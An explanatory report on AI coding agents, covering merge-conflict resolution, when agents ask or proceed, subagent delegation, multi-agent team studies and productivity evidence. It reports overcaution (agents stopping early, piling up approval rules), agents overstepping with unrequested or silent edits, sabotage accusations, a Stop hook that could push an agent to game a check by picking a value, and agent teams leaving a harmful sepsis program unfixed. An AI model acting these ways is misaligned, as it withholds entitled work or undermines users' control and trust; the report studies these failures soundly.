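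Success rates also depend on who marks the answers. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), models matched the developer's resolution on about 55% of conflicts and beat the best traditional merge tool by 18 to 22 percentage points. Much of that lead came from conflicts that the models attempted and the traditional tools declined. Another model marked the answers. Compared with human markers, it never accepted a wrong resolution but rejected about a third of the right ones, so the true success rate may be well above 55%. However, it accepted four out of five resolutions that weren't valid Java, so the researchers kept a separate, mechanical check for validity.

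When a developer mentions Copilot in a pull request comment, GitHub's agent resolves the merge conflict in its own cloud environment, confirms that the program still builds and passes its tests, and then uploads the result (*Ask @copilot to resolve merge conflicts on pull requests*). In April 2026, GitHub added a button that writes the comment for the developer (*Fix merge conflicts in three clicks with Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). The build and test checks would catch a leftover conflict marker or a call to a function that no longer exists, but they would accept a retry limit of 5, 0 or 2. A developer who uses the button still has to read what Copilot chose, at least where the two branches disagreed about what the program should do.

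CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, has an agent that resolves merge conflicts, checks that no conflict markers remain, and runs the project's build and linter. The agent declines to resolve conflicts in security-critical code, such as login and encryption. This fixed rule works even if the model fails to detect its own uncertainty, but it also leaves people to resolve easy conflicts in those files, such as when two people correct the same comment. A rule about security would not cover the retry limit, so a shop would want to add payment code to the list.

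There is little evidence that models decline to resolve merge conflicts on their own initiative. In Merge-Bench, the prompt gave models the option to decline, and CodeRabbit's agent declines because of a company rule. Neither case shows a current coding agent stopping during ordinary work because it recognized that it didn't know how to resolve a conflict. Claims that newer models do this rest on anecdotes, and readers can't judge whether a refusal was sensible unless the anecdote includes the model, the date and the conflict.

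### When a question is worth the interruption

A refusal is sensible if it costs less than the mistakes it prevents. Let p be the chance that the agent is wrong, C the cost of repairing the mistake and A the cost of asking. Then the agent should ask when

p × C > A

Suppose a wrongly resolved merge conflict takes four hours to find and repair, and a question takes up 20 minutes of a colleague's time, including getting back to other work. With a 20% chance of error, the expected repair time is 48 minutes, so the agent should ask. With a 2% chance, it is about 5 minutes, so the agent should carry on. The expected repair time equals the colleague's 20 minutes when the chance of error is about 8%.

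| Decision | Chance of error | Time to repair | Expected repair | Worth a 20-minute question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doubtful conflict | 20% | 4 hours | 48 minutes | Yes |
| A fairly clear conflict | 2% | 4 hours | 5 minutes | No |
| The name of a variable | 40% | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | No |
| Deleting old customer records | 2% | 100 hours | 2 hours | Yes |

An agent that guessed between 5 and 0 for the retry limit would be wrong about half the time, so the expected repair time would be two hours. But it may be able to find the answer in the short messages that developers usually attach to each change. One might read "no retries until the double charges stop". If reading the messages takes a minute and reduces the chance of error to 5%, the expected repair time falls to 12 minutes and the agent can proceed without asking. The agents in the Cursor user's report seem to have skipped this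 step.

The rule holds only if the answer removes all risk of error. If a chance of error q remains, asking saves only (p − q) × C. Asking a colleague who has never worked on payments might reduce the chance of error from 20% to 15%, which saves 12 minutes on average and doesn't justify a 20-minute interruption. The agent should ask the person who changed the limit, or not ask at all.

A question also wastes more time if the agent stops working while it waits for an answer. An agent that asks at one in the morning could lose seven hours. It can often avoid this by leaving the doubtful conflict unresolved, doing the parts of the job that don't depend on it and collecting its questions for the morning. Thirty separate questions at 20 minutes each would take up ten hours of people's time. If each concerned a 2% risk of a four-hour repair, asking them all would save only 2.4 hours of repairs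 on average.

A developer who judges each question by whether it turned out to be necessary will probably think the agent asks too much. If the agent's guesses are wrong 20% of the time, four in five questions will be unnecessary on average. But five questions take 100 minutes in total, while guessing all five times leads on average to one 240-minute repair. It is fairer to judge whether asking was reasonable given the information the agent had at the time.

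The hardest number for an agent to estimate is p. Hamdi and colleagues' finite-element study suggests that agents often mistake wrong work for right, and an agent that does this will set p near zero just when a question would help. C and A depend on the business, which the agent knows little about. People can usually estimate both, so it makes sense for a team to decide in advance which kinds of decision the agent should ask about, rather than leave the whole calculation to the agent.

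### Stopping too soon and asking too much

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, can be too cautious. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that on long tasks the model sometimes ends its turn before the work is done. It may list what remains, offer to continue, or stop at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. This happens more often at low and medium effort.

By the rule above, an offer to continue is of almost no use. The user has already asked for the work and will almost always say yes, so asking prevents no errors. It can also delay the work by hours. If a developer starts a job at six in the evening and the agent stops to make this offer, the job can sit idle until the next morning. A timeout doesn't usually need a person either, because the agent can run the command again or look for the cause. Stopping early with an accurate list of unfinished work is at least better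 than claiming the work is complete.

Under the heading "Keep caution from piling up", Anthropic also describes agents that ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work. It advises developers to remove some lines from their prompts and from the notes and rules that agents carry, which suggests how caution might build up. After a failed release, somebody might add a rule to ask before changing the release script. Somebody else might later add one about the database, and an agent that keeps notes might record that the user likes to confirm changes. Each line makes sense by itself, but a model that reads all of them could conclude that it should ask before correcting a spelling mistake.

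Another symptom in the guide is an agent that reports nearby problems without fixing them, or repeats existing code instead of merging the copies. Anthropic recommends telling the agent who owns the code, since the files often look the same whoever owns them. Reporting a fault and leaving it alone is appropriate when another team owns the code, because an unexpected edit gives that team more to review and could conflict with its own work. If the developer owns all of it, the same behaviour is irritating, because somebody has to send the agent back for a fix it could have made in a minute.

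Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate faults in a model it sells, so these are probably real. But "sometimes" could mean one long task in five or one in 200, and a team would need to check its own sessions to find out.

### Doing more than the request

Users of Fable 5, the first model in the same line, complained of the opposite. In *I Maxed Out Fable 5 and Regretted It*, Jozefiak (2026) describes setting the model to maximum effort on the first day. The model rewrote files it had not been asked to touch, added unnecessary layers of structure and turned a two-line fix into a refactor. The code was worse and the bill was alarming, so Jozefiak recommends high effort instead.

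Unrequested steps can also be welcome. Willison (2026) wrote in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, after two days with the model, that it would use almost any trick to reach its goal. When it opened browsers to test a layout bug, the extra steps checked the work Willison wanted, whereas Jozefiak's extra edits changed what was delivered. This distinction is useful to anyone who writes instructions, because extra checks mostly just use tokens if they run on a copy, while extra changes need review and a person may have to undo them.

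Unrequested changes do more damage when the agent doesn't mention them. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) used Claude to run experiments on AI models and found that an offhand remark, or a question meant for later, could lead it to change many settings in the next run without saying so. Breunig then had to find the changes and run the experiment again. Experiments usually change one thing at a time so that any difference in the result has a known cause, which is lost when an agent changes several settings at once.

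Breunig was writing in late November 2026, when several users had accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their machine-learning projects. The accusations rested on screenshots and hearsay, with no full records or repeatable experiments, and Breunig considers them unsubstantiated. The users did have some reason for distrust. Anthropic had given Fable 5 hidden safeguards that made it less effective at some AI development work, and withdrew them after researchers objected. It also limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, though it announced this.

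Breunig attributes many of these cases to ordinary proactivity. Users complain when an agent checks in too often, so developers train it to make assumptions and carry on. The agent seems clever when the user agrees with an assumption, but if the user disagrees and the agent never mentioned it, the result can look like sabotage. Breunig had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, and even with models that had their safety restrictions removed, which would be odd if Anthropic's restrictions were the cause. This is one person's experience and can't rule out sabotage in other projects, but it offers a simpler explanation to test first.

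Breunig finds that asking an agent why it made a change is a good way to turn up a forgotten instruction from hundreds of lines earlier, but the answer isn't evidence of a motive. A model will usually apologise to an angry user even when its choice was a good one. The session's log and the list of changed files are better evidence.

### How one model can show both faults

Excess caution and overreach occur even within a single model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* includes advice for when the model asks permission for work the user has already requested, and for when it makes unrequested fixes, writes more test files than the task called for, or rewrites whole files to make small changes.

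One possible explanation is that an agent decides whether to ask based on how sure it is, without weighing how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose an agent asks whenever it is less than 90% sure. This rule can make it both too timid and too bold. If it is 85% sure of a variable's name, it interrupts someone over a mistake that would take five minutes to correct, when the expected loss from guessing is less than a minute. If it is 95% sure that 4,000 customers should get an email about a price change, it sends the email, even though the expected loss could be hours of apologies and nobody can take the email back.

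Moving the threshold doesn't solve this. If the developer lowers it to 80%, the agent stops asking about the name but also becomes more likely to send emails without asking. If the developer raises it to 97%, the agent asks before sending the email, but also before making dozens of trivial edits. The agent needs to know which actions would have serious consequences if it got them wrong.

An agent also needs to know how far the job extends. It can be certain, and right, that a neighbouring function has a bug without knowing whether the developer wants the fix in this pull request. This is another example of the problem of unstated intent that Cognition describes. Breunig similarly says that an agent does well without detailed instructions when the user wants what the model would do anyway, as in ordinary web development, but has to guess more in unfamiliar work such as new experiments.

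Instructions written for an older model can make a newer one work less well. A developer tired of unrequested fixes from Fable 5.1 might have written "never change anything I didn't ask you to change". Fable 5.2 already tends to report faults instead of fixing them, so with the same instruction it may get even less done. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.2 has a section on reviewing instructions written for earlier models. Its general guide, *Prompting best practices*, covers 16 current Claude models and begins with how individual models differ.

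### What prompts and effort settings change

Anthropic suggests adding an instruction to Fable 5.2's system prompt, particularly at low and medium effort, that begins, "Please avoid stopping while you still owe work the user asked for." For Fable 5, it had suggested a line to prevent too much planning: "When you have enough information to act, act." Both instructions encourage the agent to act, so the prompt also needs to set limits if the agent can do anything that is hard to reverse.

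The effort setting affects both faults, but raising it doesn't fix both. Fable 5.2 is more likely to stop early at low effort, while Jozefiak got unwanted refactors from Fable 5 at maximum effort. Anthropic recommends starting Fable 5.2 at high effort, the default. In Anthropic's internal coding tests, the next level up raised scores only slightly and used many more tokens. A developer can also plan with the model at medium effort, while someone is there to answer questions, and then raise the effort for the long unattended part. The same level can mean different amounts of thinking in different models, so a setting that worked for Fable 5.1 needs testing again.

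A harness can prevent the agent from stopping. Claude Code's Stop hook runs a script whenever the agent tries to end its turn, and sends the agent back to work if the script fails. According to Anthropic, Claude Code overrides the hook after eight consecutive blocks. The hook works well for an agent that gives up at a timeout, but it can also block an agent that stops to ask a sensible question. If the agent leaves the conflict over the retry limit unresolved and stops to ask about it, the file still contains conflict markers, so the program doesn't compile, the script fails and the hook sends the agent back. The easiest way for the agent to pass the check is to pick a number. A script that accepts a written question as a valid reason to stop would avoid this.

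For experiments, Breunig wrote a skill that tells the agent to base each hypothesis on observations and change only one thing at a time. This mostly stopped the silent changes, presumably because it gave the agent a rule to apply to each edit instead of a general request to be careful.

A team can do the same for everyday work by sorting actions by how much harm a mistake would do. For the online shop, the team might let the agent fix faults in files it is already changing, but only list faults it finds elsewhere. The agent could resolve conflicts in generated files and formatting on its own. It would have to ask before choosing between two values that affect what customers pay, and before sending anything outside the project. It would carry on with other work while it waited. With Fable 5.2, changes to these instructions should go into a new conversation, because altering the system prompt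 of a stored one can make the next request fail. In a session already running, the developer can put the new instruction in the latest message.

To find out whether the instructions work, the team has to count both the stops that needed only a "yes" and the changes that somebody had to undo. A prompt that halves the number of unnecessary stops may also increase the number of changes that have to be undone.

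## Handing work to other agents, and doing it too often

An agent can ask a person for help or hand part of the job to a subagent. Both take time, so the agent has to judge whether the help is worth the delay. Agents over-delegate when they start subagents for work they could do faster or better themselves. GitHub and Anthropic both report this in their own products. Yet other projects have used dozens of agents, and in one case a thousand, to finish very large jobs. Whether delegating helps depends mostly on the size of the job and on whether it divides into parts that agents can finish separately.

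### What a subagent receives and returns

A subagent can have its own tools and instructions, but it normally starts with an empty context window, so it has to rely on the main agent's brief and whatever it can find in the project's files.

In *How we made GitHub Copilot CLI more selective about delegation*, GitHub recommends that the main agent's brief to a subagent cover what the user asked, what the main agent already knows, which part of the work the subagent owns, and what kind of result to return. Suppose an online shop refunds too much on discounted orders, and the main agent has already confirmed that the amounts in the database are correct. If it tells the subagent only to "look into the refund bug", the subagent will probably start with the database. The main agent would do better to tell the subagent that those amounts are correct, limit the search to the code that contacts the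 payment company, and ask for the faulty line without any edits.

Subagents can do several things at once, such as searching three services for the same fault. They can also keep the main agent's context short. A search through server logs might produce 200,000 tokens of output, which a subagent can read and reduce to the two lines the main agent needs. This can be worthwhile even if the main agent has to wait, because a shorter session is less likely to need compaction and lose early instructions.

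The main agent also misses anything the subagent leaves out. For example, a subagent searching the logs for a refund bug may not mention a warning about failed payments that the main agent might have noticed if it had read the logs itself.

Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) recommends subagents when a long context is measurably hurting the main agent's work, when several tasks can run in parallel, or when a single agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions.

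### When splitting a job saves time

The main agent needs time to write the briefs and to combine the results. If the work divides evenly among n subagents, then

total time = briefing + work / n + integration

These invented timings compare a small job and a large one, each split three ways:

| | Small job | Large job |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 12 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Briefing three subagents | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
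| Parallel work | 4 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Integration | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Total with subagents | 15 minutes | 61 minutes |

Splitting the small job makes it three minutes slower, because the subagents save eight minutes but briefing them and integrating their results takes 11. With the same overhead, a three-way split saves time only on jobs that would take one agent more than 16.5 minutes. Splitting the large job cuts its time by about half.

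Subagents use more tokens even when they save time. Splitting the small job raises the agents' combined working time from 12 minutes to 23, and splitting the large one raises it from 120 minutes to 141. If cost is proportional to working time, splitting nearly doubles the cost of the small job and adds about 18% to the cost of the large one.

Adding subagents doesn't always save time. In the large job, briefing each subagent takes two minutes and integrating its work takes five. If those figures stay the same, four subagents finish in 58 minutes, eight in 71 and twelve in 94. An uneven split also reduces the saving. If the three parts take 20, 30 and 70 minutes, two subagents finish early and the job takes 91 minutes.

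An agent has to estimate all this before it starts, when it may not know how long the work will take. It can start alone and bring in subagents if the job proves to be large. Switching takes little extra work if the agent has kept notes on what it has learned and can use them to brief the subagents.

### Handoffs that slow the work down

GitHub looked for over-delegation in Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent, by having language models read complete session records. The main agent started subagents for jobs that were already narrow or that the brief described in full. The subagents then searched the project again for things the main agent had already found. Some looked for files that had moved, or used paths that were wrong for the folder they were in. The main agent often sat idle while the subagents worked, so delegating didn't get work done in parallel.

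GitHub changed the harness's instructions so that, for focused work, the main agent finds, reads and edits the file and checks the result itself. It delegates when a task needs broad exploration, a separate context or parallel work, and it is supposed to do other work while the subagent runs. When the task narrows again, it goes back to working alone.

After offline tests, GitHub ran an A/B test comparing users of the new version with users of the old one. Tool failures per session fell by 23%, with search failures down 27% and failed edits down 18%. Waiting time fell by 5% at the 95th percentile, which represents the slowest sessions, and by 3% at the 75th. GitHub measured no loss of quality and has since given the change to all Copilot CLI users.

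A tool call can fail without the task failing, because an agent that looks in the wrong folder will usually look again. That may be why a 23% drop in failures cut waiting by only 5%, or one minute in a session with 20 minutes of waiting. GitHub was testing its own product, and it gives no sample size, margin of error or definition of its quality metrics. It also doesn't name the models, so the result may not hold for newer ones. Still, a comparison on live sessions is better evidence than a few complaints, and it shows that a team can reduce over-delegation by changing the instructions alone.

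Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has the same tendency. In its prompting guide, Anthropic addresses sessions that "start more subagents than the task needs" and tells developers to set expectations for subagents. A developer might, for example, tell the agent to do the work itself unless at least two parts can run at the same time and each would take more than ten minutes. Anthropic also recommends low effort for fast subagents, which makes each one cheaper but doesn't remove the time spent briefing subagents and integrating their work.

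Developers can also over-delegate by designing a product with too many agents. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that companies building customer-facing agents often gave each team or type of problem its own subagent, so the software mirrored the organisation chart. One company had about a dozen specialist subagents, which kept customers waiting and made it hard to maintain a consistent tone. In comparisons across several companies, a single agent that loaded instruction files as needed frequently gave better results than the subagent design, often faster and at lower cost. These were mostly not coding agents, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the subagent design did better. But fewer subagents generally means fewer tokens sold, so Anthropic has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

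### A manager and its engineers

The case for more agents is stronger on long projects. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested a team made up of a manager and several engineers, all running the same model. The manager studies the project and draws a dependency graph, which records which pieces of code need other pieces to exist first. It assigns a piece only when everything that piece depends on is finished and merged:

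ready(v) ⇔ every piece that v depends on is in the main branch

In a web shop, the code that calculates tax might have to be written before the checkout page, while the page that lists products could be written at the same time. Files that depend heavily on each other go to the same engineer. Each engineer works in a separate copy of the project, runs the relevant tests, submits its changes and must resolve any merge conflict it causes. The manager then updates the graph and hands out the next piece of work.

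Geng and Neubig compared this team with a single agent on two benchmarks. Commit0-Lite asks for a Python library that passes a set of unit tests. PaperBench asks for the code behind a published paper, and another model grades the code. The team had four engineers on Commit0-Lite and two on PaperBench. Cost and running time are given as multiples of the single agent's.

| Benchmark and model | One agent | Team | Cost | Running time |
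|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 63.3% | 2.0× | 1.2× |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5% | 36.1% | 2.4× | 1.2× |
| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | 38.0% | 45.4% | 1.7× | 1.2× |
| Commit0-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 59.1% | 4.3× | 2.3× |
| Commit0-Lite, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3% | 57.0% | 2.8× | 2.5× |
| Commit0-Lite, GLM 4.7 | 42.9% | 46.5% | 2.9× | 1.6× |

The team scored higher in every row, but the two gains in Geng and Neubig's summary, 25.6 and 14.7 points, both came from MiniMax 2.5. Sonnet 4.5 gained about six points on each benchmark, and on Commit0-Lite it cost more than four times as much.

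The team was also slower in every row. The engineers work in parallel, but their changes merge into the main branch one at a time, after tests, and the manager needs time to plan. These results therefore support using a team to get more of the work right, but not to finish sooner.

The team also did more work than the single agent, which could explain part of its gain. With Sonnet 4.5 on Commit0-Lite, the team averaged 313 steps and the single agent averaged 85. But when Geng and Neubig raised the single agent's limit from 100 steps to 200, its scores barely rose and in some cases fell, so a single agent apparently couldn't make good use of more steps.

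Giving each engineer a separate copy of the project was also important. When Sonnet 4.5's engineers shared one copy and the manager only told them to stay out of each other's files, they scored 55.5% on PaperBench, slightly worse than one agent alone. On Commit0-Lite, going from four engineers to eight lowered the score and raised the cost.

The manager's choices could matter more than the number of engineers. In one run on a machine-learning library called minitorch, the manager never assigned autodiff.py, a file that many of the tests depended on. The team passed 8.7% of the tests, while a single agent passed 17.4%. In another run, an engineer worked on that file at length, and the team passed 34.3%. These are single runs, but they show how a bad plan can waste the work of several agents even when each one follows its instructions.

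Geng and Neubig recommend starting with a team on long projects instead of trying a single agent first, because they find that using one and then the other costs nearly as much as the sum of the two. Their figures are exactly that sum, because they count the cost of both attempts for every task. A developer who used the team only after the single agent failed would pay less. That may be the better plan for a model like Sonnet 4.5, which gained only six points from a team.

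### What made the compiler and the Fermat proof divisible

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a much larger team with no manager. In February 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 agents running Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor.

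Each agent chose its own tasks and claimed each one by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to pick another. Each agent then worked on its own copy, merged in the others' changes, uploaded the result and removed its text file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents resolved them.

This worked well at first because a compiler's test suite contains hundreds of separate tests. One agent could fix the handling of "if" statements while another worked on functions. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program.

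This progress stopped at the Linux kernel, where sixteen agents did no better than one. The kernel either starts or it doesn't, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, to get the agents working in parallel again. A new test script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the selection was free of faults. If it failed, the script could hand some of the files back to GCC and try again. When any of 100 files could be the bad one, halving the group each time isolates it in about seven rounds. Each agent could now look for a different bug in different files. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, so the agents later had to search for pairs as well.

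The agents worked without supervision, but a person had set up the job so that it could be divided among them. Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and the surrounding tools, and stresses that the tests must be nearly perfect or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Even so, late in the project new features kept breaking old ones. Programs built with the compiler run more slowly than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off, and on ordinary PC processors the compiler still calls GCC for one stage of starting Linux. An outside review on the website of Modular, an AI software company, compares the compiler to a competent textbook one that strong undergraduates might build early in a project.

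Work on a mathematical proof can be split among agents even more cleanly. In August 2026, dozens of agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using an internal model that Anthropic compares to Fable 5.1. The proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Early attempts failed even though the model could do the mathematics. The agents lost track of the state of the project and, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), duplicated each other's work. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a Columbia University group's platform that keeps a graph of all the statements and what each depends on. An agent could look up which statements were ready to prove, or search for an existing one. The platform also kept statements and proofs in separate files, so the agents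 rarely had to edit the same file.

A theorem's statement specifies exactly what other agents can rely on, so one agent can use the theorem in its own proof while another is still proving it. Nothing has to change once the theorem is proved. In most software, a function's name and inputs specify much less. An agent that calls a "refund" function may not know whether it also sends the customer an email.

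The weak point is a false statement, which wastes the time of everyone who relies on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early. The agents also corrected each other's plans. On the fourth day, one noticed that a step labelled as a few days' work depended on a theorem expected to take months.

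The team could be much larger by November. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents running an early version of that model reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a person directing them. One agent led the others, and they claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database. Together they used a third as many output tokens as the first team.

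The second team had an easier start, though. Anthropic gave it 60 statements to prove as milestones, the definitions those statements used, and 47 proved results from the first project, so the team didn't have to do much of the work of dividing up the task. Anthropic also gave each agent its own small virtual machine. On a single shared machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had run out of memory, disk space or processing power.

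Ordinary software is harder to divide among agents, because its parts keep changing and depend on each other. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), groups of agents had 12 hours to build an online fantasy game. As the groups grew from 10 agents to 80, a smaller share of their pull requests was merged. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few from either model were merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents worked on the same files and still merged most of their work.

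All the games were bad, whichever model the agents used. They ran too fast or too slow for a person to play, and their controls were baffling. Appointing one agent as chief executive or prescribing roles made little difference. A manager helped in Geng and Neubig's study, but their benchmarks came with tests or a paper to reproduce. There was no test of whether the game was fun, so the agents had no failed check to show them what to work on next.

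In the same research, a search for security flaws went better, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the other agents' work. Forty-five agents running Mythos Preview, with a forum for sharing findings, found 266 flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents that worked separately found 21 with about a quarter of the tokens. About half of the 266 flaws were in places the separate agents had not been told to search. In the places both covered, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token, so sharing findings may have added little.

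### When no agent is responsible for the whole

Dividing a job can also leave nobody checking whether the finished program does what it should. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

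The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. At those prices, the budget covered treatment for only 14 patients, so a program that stayed within it would miss at least half the cases. The researchers wanted to know which goal the agents would give up.

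Teams usually missed more sepsis cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and five or less with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models don't always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

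Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a crowd often fail to help. The manager gave each coder one module. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data and so discover that it missed sick patients. When an agent on a team did discover this, it was more likely to leave the problem alone because it lay outside its own module. As a result, no agent fixed the program, though developers usually do want agents to keep to their assigned modules, and unrequested edits cause problems too.

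The researchers then tried several changes to the team. The table shows how much each change raised the share of sepsis cases caught compared with the plain team, averaged across five Claude models. The last column gives an estimate of how much of that gain comes from agents testing the whole program, finding the harm and trying to fix it.

| Change | Gain, in points | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
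|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| A coder appointed as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| A safety document from the manager | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document together | 31.8 | 62% |

The gain from group chat could be chance. The safety document helped, apparently by making each coder more cautious within its own module, but it didn't make agents test more. The combination was the most reliable remedy on both programming tasks, although with Opus 4.6 it only partly closed the gap on news articles. Having agents review one another's modules didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

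The percentages in the last column are less certain than the gains. Sonnet 4.6 already knew each run's result when it read the session records and judged whether agents had tested for, found and fixed the harm. It had to support every judgment with a quotation, but knowing the result could still have influenced what it looked for. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap much less well. The study also covers only Claude models and treats the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one.

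How the developer assigns responsibility seems to matter a lot. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. The safety lead was assigned to check the integrated program and was allowed to edit any file in it. A developer who splits work on an online shop among several agents could appoint a similar lead to place an order, pay for it and request a refund after every merge. The lead would also fix whatever fails, whichever agent wrote it.

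## What engineering teams have measured and reported

A company that pays for coding agents usually wants to release more software, release it sooner or need fewer people. Good benchmark scores don't guarantee any of these, because somebody still has to decide what to build, review the changes and fix faults after release. Researchers have studied the effect on real work through randomised trials, developers' records and surveys. The companies that build the agents have published figures about their own staff, and some developers have described how they work with agents. Nearly everyone reports far more code, but the best evidence on software releases shows a much smaller increase.

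### Randomised trials

Comparing developers who use AI with those who don't can mislead, because the two groups may differ in skill or in the kind of work they do. A randomised trial avoids this problem. METR ran one in early 2025, randomly deciding which tasks open-source developers could use AI on. Quartz (2026) reports that the developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had finished 20% faster.

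The developers used models from around the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is weak evidence about agents in late 2026. Their mistaken belief that AI had sped them up is more concerning, because the easiest way for a company to find out whether AI helps is to ask its developers.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but METR (2026) considers the results unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to decline, so the trial would have understated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered.

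A pilot from November 2026 avoids the problem by letting everybody use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same script for fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further) run as fast as possible. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

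Fable 5 came out four months after Opus 4.6, so this is a large gain in a short time. But the pilot compares only the two models, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI. The task also has a target that a program can measure, and agents do best on that kind of work. The hours include only active human work, so they don't show how much sooner the job was finished. METR was mainly testing the method and published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full studies.

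### Records from 100,000 developers

The best evidence on how coding agents affect released software comes from GitHub, where many teams store and review their code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026. The economists, from MIT and the Wharton School, had funding from Wharton's Mack Institute for Innovation Management and the Chicago AI Incubator. They also used internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

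The researchers compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. Using non-adopters from the same year could have skewed the estimates, because some of those developers were probably using AI privately. The tools fall into three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three. A commit is a set of related changes that a developer records together, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

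| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The effect shrinks at every stage between writing code and releasing it. Considered separately, agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. A manager who counted only lines of code would greatly overestimate the improvement in releases, which was useful but ordinary.

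Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of them. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest number of users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

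Because this wasn't a randomised trial, the tool could look better than it is if developers adopted it just as they started a busy project. The researchers reduced this risk by choosing comparison developers who were equally active beforehand, and by checking that the same method didn't find similar effects for coding tools without AI. They couldn't measure the quality of the code directly, and their data leave out software that companies write for internal use. Timing could also matter. Quartz notes that code written today may ship months later, and that agents able to work alone became widely available only in mid-2025. The paper dates from May 2026, before Fable 5.

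A Harvard study covers the corporate work that GitHub's public data miss. Fiona Chen and James Stratton analysed records of about 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams and describes the preliminary results on its website. Engineers wrote code faster with AI tools, with no apparent loss of quality, but the companies did not ship significantly more features, and engineers did not move to more valuable work. Jellyfish has a commercial interest in persuading companies to measure their engineering teams, though these results don't obviously promote AI tools. Many of the companies were still at an early stage of adopting AI, so the results probably reflect mostly older tools.

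Survey figures are more favorable. In METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI had raised the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2 times, though METR sees reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. METR's own researchers reported the smallest gains of any group, according to O'Reilly, the technology publisher. They may have been more careful because they knew how wrong developers had been about their own speed in 2025. AI may also help less with the work they do.

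### How a team can write more code and deliver the same amount

The simplest explanation is that pull requests queue for review. Suppose a team opens 20 pull requests a week and its reviewers have time for 25, so nothing waits for long. The team then adopts agents and opens 40. In earlier research by Jellyfish, pull requests written with AI contained 18% more code on average. If review time is proportional to length, the reviewers can now handle only about 21 a week, so the team delivers about 5% more than before despite opening twice as many pull requests.

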